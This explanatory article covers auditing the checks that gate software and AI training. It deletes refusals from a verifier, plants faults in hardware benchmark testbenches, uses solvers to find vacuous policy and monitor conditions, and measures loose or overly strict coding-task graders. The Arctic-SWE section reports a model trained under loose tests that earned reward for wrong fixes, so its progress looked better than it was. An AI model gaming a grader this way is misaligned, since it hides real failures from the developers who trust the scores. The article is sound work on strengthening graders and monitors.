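### Testing five refusals

This function checks a refund and returns its reasons for refusing. An empty list means that the refund may go ahead.

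```python
def check_refund(amount, paid, days, items, approved):
    reasons = []
    if amount <= 0:
        reasons.append("not positive")
    if amount > paid:
        reasons.append("more than paid")
    if days > 30:
        reasons.append("too late")
    if amount > 500 and not approved:
        reasons.append("needs approval")
    if items < 1 and items > 10:
        reasons.append("item count")
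    return reasons

def test_check_refund():
    assert check_refund(40, 60, 5, 1, False) == []
    assert check_refund(-5, 60, 5, 1, False) != []
    assert check_refund(80, 60, 45, 1, False) != []
```

The last rule should refuse a refund for fewer than 1 or more than 10 items, but its author wrote `and` instead of `or`.

There are three ways to examine the function. The first is to plant one violation of each rule and count the refusals. The second is to delete one refusal at a time and see whether the function's own tests fail. The third is to use a solver such as Z3 to check, for each rule, whether any input meets its condition.

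| Refusal | Planted violation | Tests notice the deletion | Some input can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not positive | refused | yes | yes |
| More than paid | refused | no | yes |
| Too late | refused | no | yes |
| Needs approval | refused | no | yes |
| Item count | accepted | no | no |

Four of the five rules work today, but the tests would catch a later mistake in only one of them. No test covers the approval rule. The last test triggers two refusals, "more than paid" and "too late", but it checks only that the list is not empty, so it would still pass if either one disappeared. Requiring the exact list, `["more than paid", "too late"]`, would catch the loss of either.

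The item-count rule needs to be fixed before anyone can test it. A planted refund for 12 items shows that something is wrong, and the solver shows that the rule's condition can never be met, because no number is both below 1 and above 10.

A solver needs constraints that specify which inputs are possible. Given only the condition in `too_many_failures`, it would return 600 failures out of 100 attempts. It can prove that the alarm never sounds only with the added constraint that failures cannot exceed attempts.

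None of the three methods would reveal a rule that nobody thought of. For example, if nobody realized that the shop should also refuse refunds to customers other than the buyer, there would be no refusal to delete and no condition to solve, and a tester would not know to plant a violation.

### Deleting refusals from an evidence verifier

Hill applied the second method to a verifier Hill had written. The verifier receives a bundle of result files with headline numbers, and should accept the bundle only if the files support the numbers. An outside engineer had shown that it accepted a bundle with false numbers, and had supplied a fix. Hill adopted the fix, then found by hand four more ways to get a false bundle accepted. These discoveries led to the study, published in August 2026, of how many of the verifier's refusals anyone had ever seen work.

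A script found every statement that records a reason for refusal and replaced one at a time with a statement that does nothing. Hill counted a deletion as caught if any of three things happened:

- The verifier's own tests failed.
- The verifier stopped accepting a bundle known to be valid.
- The verifier stopped refusing one of 16 bundles that Hill had tampered with earlier to prove that it could refuse.

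The tests detected the removal of 37 of the verifier's 112 refusals but missed the other 75. The 16 tampered bundles alone would have detected only 10 of these removals.

Those bundles could not have caught more than 16 deletions, however well Hill had chosen them. Deleting a refusal lets a bundle through only if no other refusal rejects it. The refund that was both too large and too late, for example, would still be rejected if either refusal were deleted. Each bundle can therefore expose at most one deletion, so a collection of one example per imagined attack catches a smaller share of deletions as the verifier grows.

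Hill then fixed the four flaws found by hand and added a tampered bundle for each. This barely changed the result:

| Version of the verifier | Refusals scored | Deletions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before the four fixes | 112 | 37 (33%) |
| After the four fixes | 119 | 39 (33%) |
| After 75 tests aimed at surviving refusals | 119 | 112 (94%) |
| Later version with more refusals and tests | 143 | 143 (100%) |

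The fixes closed four real gaps but added seven refusals. The tests and tampered bundles covered only two of those refusals. The number caught among the original 112 stayed at 37.

The jump to 94% was to be expected, because each new test required the exact list of reasons from one refusal and so had to fail when that refusal disappeared. Writing the tests did show that nearly every refusal could be triggered by some input, which nobody had known in advance. The score also fell several times later, whenever Hill added refusals without tests. The verifier's automatic checks now require a score of at least 99%, and a run over 143 refusals takes less than six minutes.

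A score of 100% doesn't make the verifier correct. Three of the four flaws bypassed refusals among the 75 survivors, so the survivors were a useful guide to the problems. The fourth flaw was a missing refusal, which deleting existing refusals cannot reveal. The outside engineer later found another bundle that the version scoring 100% wrongly accepts. All the figures come from one verifier, measured by its own author.

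### Access policies and AI-written monitors

A solver is especially useful for access policies, because their rules are simple enough to analyse for every possible request. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses a language model to translate plain-English rules for AI agents into Cedar, a policy language. The Cedar Analysis tool then turns each policy into a formula and looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain conditions that can never be met, and the results guide corrections. AWS describes the tool as open source in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, so others can run it on their own policies.

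The effect of an impossible condition depends on whether the rule permits or forbids something. Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, so if the rule permitting refunds can never apply, refunds stop working and somebody complains. Nobody notices when a rule forbidding large refunds can never apply, though other rules may then let those refunds through. Rules that forbid are therefore the ones that most need checking with a solver or a planted violation.

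AWS reports that this feedback significantly improves the accuracy of the generated policies. But published rates of vacuity in AI-written policies, alert rules or runtime monitors are hard to find. The closest figures are the earlier ones for AI-written hardware assertions, which ranged from about 3% to 33%.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that language models can help translate requirements into temporal logic, but that the step from logic to a working monitor must remain formal. This protects against mistakes in building the monitor, but the requirement can still be vacuous through antecedent failure. If the model writes "every `payment_failed` event leads to an alert" and the system calls the event `payment_error`, even a correctly built monitor will never raise an alarm.

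### Auditing the graders of hardware benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI-written chip designs use a testbench as the grader, which feeds signals into a design, compares the outputs with expected values and reports whether the design passed. Bhadra (2026) tested such testbenches in *GateTruth* by planting small faults, such as an inverted output or a reversed comparison, in the benchmarks' reference designs.

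The main target was RTLLM v2.0, a widely used benchmark with 50 designs, of which 46 could be audited. The median testbench caught 74.0% of the faults in its design. Thirteen testbenches caught every fault, and the other 33 fell below Bhadra's threshold of 95%. The median was 61.4% in the third of designs with the most possible faults, where grading matters most, and 100% in the third with the fewest.

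Three testbenches caught none of the faults they were tested on. One was tested on a single fault and another on ten faults of the same type, so these results do not show that the testbenches accept everything. But in two of the three designs, the missed faults included an inverted main output, so an AI-written design with the same mistake would pass.

A benchmark can be too lenient on one task and impossible to pass on another. In one case, the reference design for a divider failed its own testbench, giving a wrong answer even for 123 divided by 123.

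Bhadra also audited a suite of 60 testbenches made for the project, which AI coding assistants had largely drafted and Bhadra had reviewed. At first, all 60 seemed to meet the threshold. The corrected number is 46, for two reasons:

- Bhadra had excluded 72 faults after reasoning that they did not change the design's behaviour. When Bhadra put them back, the testbenches caught 36, so the reasoning was wrong for at least half of them.
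- The tool had counted a fault as caught if the altered design did not compile, or if a separate formal check found it. Neither shows that the testbench works.

A more serious error had not yet affected the published figures. If the hidden tests were missing, every altered design failed for that reason, and the tool reported that the testbench had caught all 11 faults. Hill made the same kind of mistake. The first run after the four fixes reported that the tests caught all 119 deletions, because two tests were already failing before the script deleted anything.

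In both cases an error looked like perfect strictness, whereas in the blocklist function an error looks like permission. Both tools now start only if the unaltered version passes, which keeps an unrelated failure from inflating the score. Bhadra also planted a testbench that always reports success, and the tool correctly gave it 0%, which confirms that the tool can give a low score.

Some graders cannot be audited this way. NVIDIA withholds the reference solutions for its CVDP benchmark to keep them out of training data, so outsiders have no correct design to plant faults in.

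### Coding tasks that are too loose or too strict

Graders also supply the reward when developers train coding agents. A typical task consists of a reported issue, a reference fix and some tests. The usual validation requires that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference fix, so it checks whether they reject incorrect code on only one example.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checked the tests for 17,861 Python tasks that had passed this validation. For each task, an AI agent wrote plausible but wrong fixes, such as one that handles only the example in the issue, and correct fixes that differed from the reference. It then ran them all through the grader used in training. The tests were too loose if a wrong fix earned full reward and too strict if a correct fix earned nothing.

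| Verdict | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too loose | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests too strict | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference fix does not solve the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Usable, in some cases after rewriting the issue | 7,500 | 42.0% |
| Other | 56 | 0.3% |

Most of the loose tests are weak rather than vacuous, since they accept some wrong fix but reject the original fault. One is nearly vacuous. The image library Pillow crashed when inverting a black-and-white image. The only test that determined the reward called the function and ignored the result, so a "fix" that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

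In a task with strict tests, a program's help text omitted one option. The agent added it to the printed text, as the issue asked, but received no credit because the test required the function to return the text instead of printing it.

The agent judged which fixes were wrong, so some labels are probably mistaken. When the same model later tried to strengthen the 5,351 loose tests, it decided that 281 of them were not loose. The agent may also have missed wrong fixes that would have passed, so some of the tasks it did not label as loose may be loose too.

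Liu and colleagues then examined whether loose tests affect training. They strengthened the tests of 4,889 tasks, changing nothing else about the tasks, and trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

| | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks mastered by update 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark | at most 55.5% through update 350 | 59.1% at update 200 |

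The model with the looser grader seemed to learn faster but did worse on new problems, which is direct evidence that a weak grader can harm training while making progress look better. Some of the model's apparent progress probably came from wrong fixes that the original tests accepted. Most comparisons in the paper rest on one training run per version, so the exact gap is uncertain, and the experiment does not identify which bad habits the model learned. It also covers only models that write code under weak tests, not models that write the tests.

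### Faults close to the boundary

A grader can score well on planted faults just because the faults are obvious. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. Their grader is for tasks in which agents recreate scientific programs from examples. It compares the outputs of the original and recreated programs, allowing small numerical differences. The grader rejected all the conspicuous errors in a first test, but the researchers thought this result probably overstated its reliability.

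They therefore built harder cases. They changed numbers by slightly less and slightly more than the permitted difference, replaced the output with the correct one for a different input, and produced outputs that ignored one of the inputs. The last two resemble real failures. In one evaluation, 1,591 of the 2,781 runnable programs that an agent submitted gave the same output for different hidden inputs.

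After adjustments, the grader accepted all 7,065 valid outputs and rejected all 28,808 invalid ones. Li and colleagues had used these cases to set the permitted differences, so the perfect score is weak evidence. They then froze the grader and made 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks:

| | Cases | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid outputs | 800 | 3 accepted |
| Valid outputs | 400 | 6 rejected |

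Two of the three accepted outputs differed from the correct one by less than the permitted amount. All six rejected outputs described the right surface but divided it into different pieces. In a separate comparison with human judgements on 200 cases, the grader had a 2% error rate in each direction.

Language models that act as graders can also be tested with planted faults, even though they have no fixed boundary to probe. Hill describes a study in which Delcourt and colleagues planted 547 defects in software design diagrams and gave the diagrams to six versions of a language-model judge. On average, the judges reported 82.4% of the defects. Delcourt and colleagues warn that easy defects inflate such averages, so the rate for each type of defect is more useful than the overall rate.
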